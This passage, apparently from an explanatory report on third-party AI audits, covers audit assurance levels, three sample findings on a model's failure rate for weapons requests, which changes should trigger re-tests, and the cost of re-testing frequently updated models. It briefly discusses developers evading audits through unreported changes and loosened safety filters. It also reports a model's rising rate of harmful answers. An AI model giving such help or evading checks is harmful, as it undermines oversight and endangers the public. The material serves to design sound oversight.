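| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several audit teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

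In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with large investments. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Like the Common Criteria levels, AALs describe the depth of an audit. They don't measure sampling error, so three failures in 913 trials give the same upper bound at AAL-1 as at AAL-4. The higher level gives more reason to believe that the developer tested the right model and reported every run. The AAL-1 conclusion in the table would be hard to interpret without the number of trials, because "no sign" could mean no failures in ten attempts or in 10,000. A finding should therefore report both the level and the statistical uncertainty.

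A low level is often enough to show that a system is unsafe, because even an auditor with an ordinary customer account can find a serious failure.

### Three sample findings

Brundage and colleagues recommend that a report give the scope and any exclusions, the assurance level, the conclusions with their reasoning, and recommendations. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) offer a report template based on business accounting practice. They tried their wider process on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing aid.

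The samples below apply to the claim that a model gives usable help with fewer than 1% of a defined class of weapons requests. With 913 trials, four or fewer failures support the claim, five to fourteen are inconclusive, and fifteen or more put the 95% lower bound above 1%. The auditor used only the public interface, so the test doesn't qualify for an AAL.

With three failures, the finding could read:

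> The evidence supports the claim that Model M, version 2026-09-14, gives usable help with fewer than 1% of requests in the defined class. On October 5–7, 2026, the auditor sent 913 different English requests, once each, through the public interface at default settings. Three answers gave usable help (0.33%, with a 95% upper bound of 0.85%). The finding does not cover repeated attempts, other languages or use with tools. The auditor relied on the developer's written statement that the version did not change during the test. No assurance level applies. The finding expires on January 5, 2027, or on the first change that requires a full re-test, whichever comes first.

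With 19 failures:

> The verdict is "not supported" because the evidence contradicts the claim that Model M, version 2026-09-14, gives usable help with fewer than 1% of requests in the defined class. On October 5–7, 2026, the auditor sent 913 different English requests, once each, through the public interface at default settings. Nineteen answers gave usable help (2.1%, with a 95% lower bound of 1.4%). No assurance level applies. The finding does not expire for this version and does not apply to later versions.

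With eight failures:

> The finding is "undetermined" because the test does not show whether Model M, version 2026-09-14, gives usable help with fewer than 1% of requests in the defined class. On October 5–7, 2026, the auditor sent 913 different English requests, once each, through the public interface at default settings. Eight answers gave usable help (0.88%, with one-sided 95% bounds of 0.4% and 1.6%). No assurance level applies, and the developer may not describe this result as a pass. The finding expires when the auditor completes the larger test already in the registered plan, or on January 5, 2027, whichever comes first.

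The second sample uses "contradicts" because some readers would take "not supported" to mean that the auditor had too little evidence. It has no expiry date because a developer shouldn't be able to escape a bad result by waiting. The 90-day limit in the other two is a judgment call. The weights don't change on their own, but users find new ways to phrase requests, and a hosted system can change without the auditor's knowledge.

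### Changes that should trigger a re-test

When a company changes approved aircraft software, the FAA expects a change impact analysis, which identifies what changed, what the change affects and what needs retesting. Engineers can often trace a changed line of code to the functions that depend on it. Nobody can reliably trace changes in a model's weights to their effects in this way, and fine-tuning on one subject can alter behavior on another. New weights should therefore trigger a full re-test, even if the developer calls the update minor.

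Changes to the system around the weights, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift, can also make a finding out of date. So can using the system for a new purpose. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost after reusing software that had worked on Ariane 4, which had a different flight path.

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New weights, including any fine-tuning | Full re-test |
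| A replaced or loosened safety filter, or new rules for choosing between models | Full re-test |
| New tools, memory or languages that the claim covers | Full re-test, with items that use the new feature |
| A new system prompt or default effort level | Partial re-test |
| New hardware, numerical format or serving software | Partial re-test |
| A serious incident or a newly published attack | Partial re-test, with new items based on it |
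| An error in the grading guide or judge model | Re-scoring of all the stored answers |
| Changes to billing or page design | None, once the auditor confirms that requests and answers are unaffected |

In a partial re-test, the auditor might send 200 new prompts and order a full re-test if at least three fail. If the failure rate had risen from 0.33% to 3%, this would detect the change about 94% of the time. If nothing had changed, it would raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. But it would detect a rise to 1.5% only 58% of the time, so a partial re-test is good at catching large increases but can't replace the original evidence that the rate is under 1%.

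### Re-testing a system that changes every few weeks

A developer that releases new weights every three weeks produces about 17 versions a year. A full AAL-1 audit of each would cost roughly $5 million to $10 million a year, and some audits would finish after the next version had replaced the one they covered. Repeating only the failure-rate test is much cheaper. If each prompt costs $50 to write and check, 913 new prompts cost about $46,000 per test, or $780,000 for 17 tests, plus grading. Reusing prompts would save money, but the developer's servers would already have received them.

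Frequent testing also produces more wrong audit results by chance. If all 17 versions had a true failure rate of exactly 1%, there would be a 58% chance that at least one passed. If they all had a rate of 0.2%, well within the claim, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one didn't pass. The audit contract should therefore specify in advance what happens after a single bad result, such as a larger test, and customers shouldn't treat one pass as evidence about the whole series.

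Relying on an old certificate can be far worse. On the OpenAI safety test described earlier, the failure rate rose from 0.2% for GPT-5.4-Thinking to 3.7% for GPT-5.5. If users sent 10,000 such requests a week, harmful answers would rise from about 20 to 370 a week, while the old certificate would still list the failure rate as "under 1%".

For new weights, a failure-rate test costs little compared with that risk, at least when the system is widely used and the harm is serious. Brundage and colleagues suggest assessing slow-changing matters such as a company's governance once or twice a year, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring the public interface continuously. An auditor could follow that schedule by testing the failure rate of every new set of weights and repeating the deeper audit once or twice a year.

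Developers should be able to release an urgent repair without waiting for a certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and is flagged or downgraded when one of them changes. A developer could then release a better filter immediately, and the public record would show "changed since testing" until the auditor had checked it. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a flag or downgrade, so the contract should list which changes count and require the developer to report them before release. Between audits, the auditor can keep sending the original test's fixed prompts to look for unreported changes.
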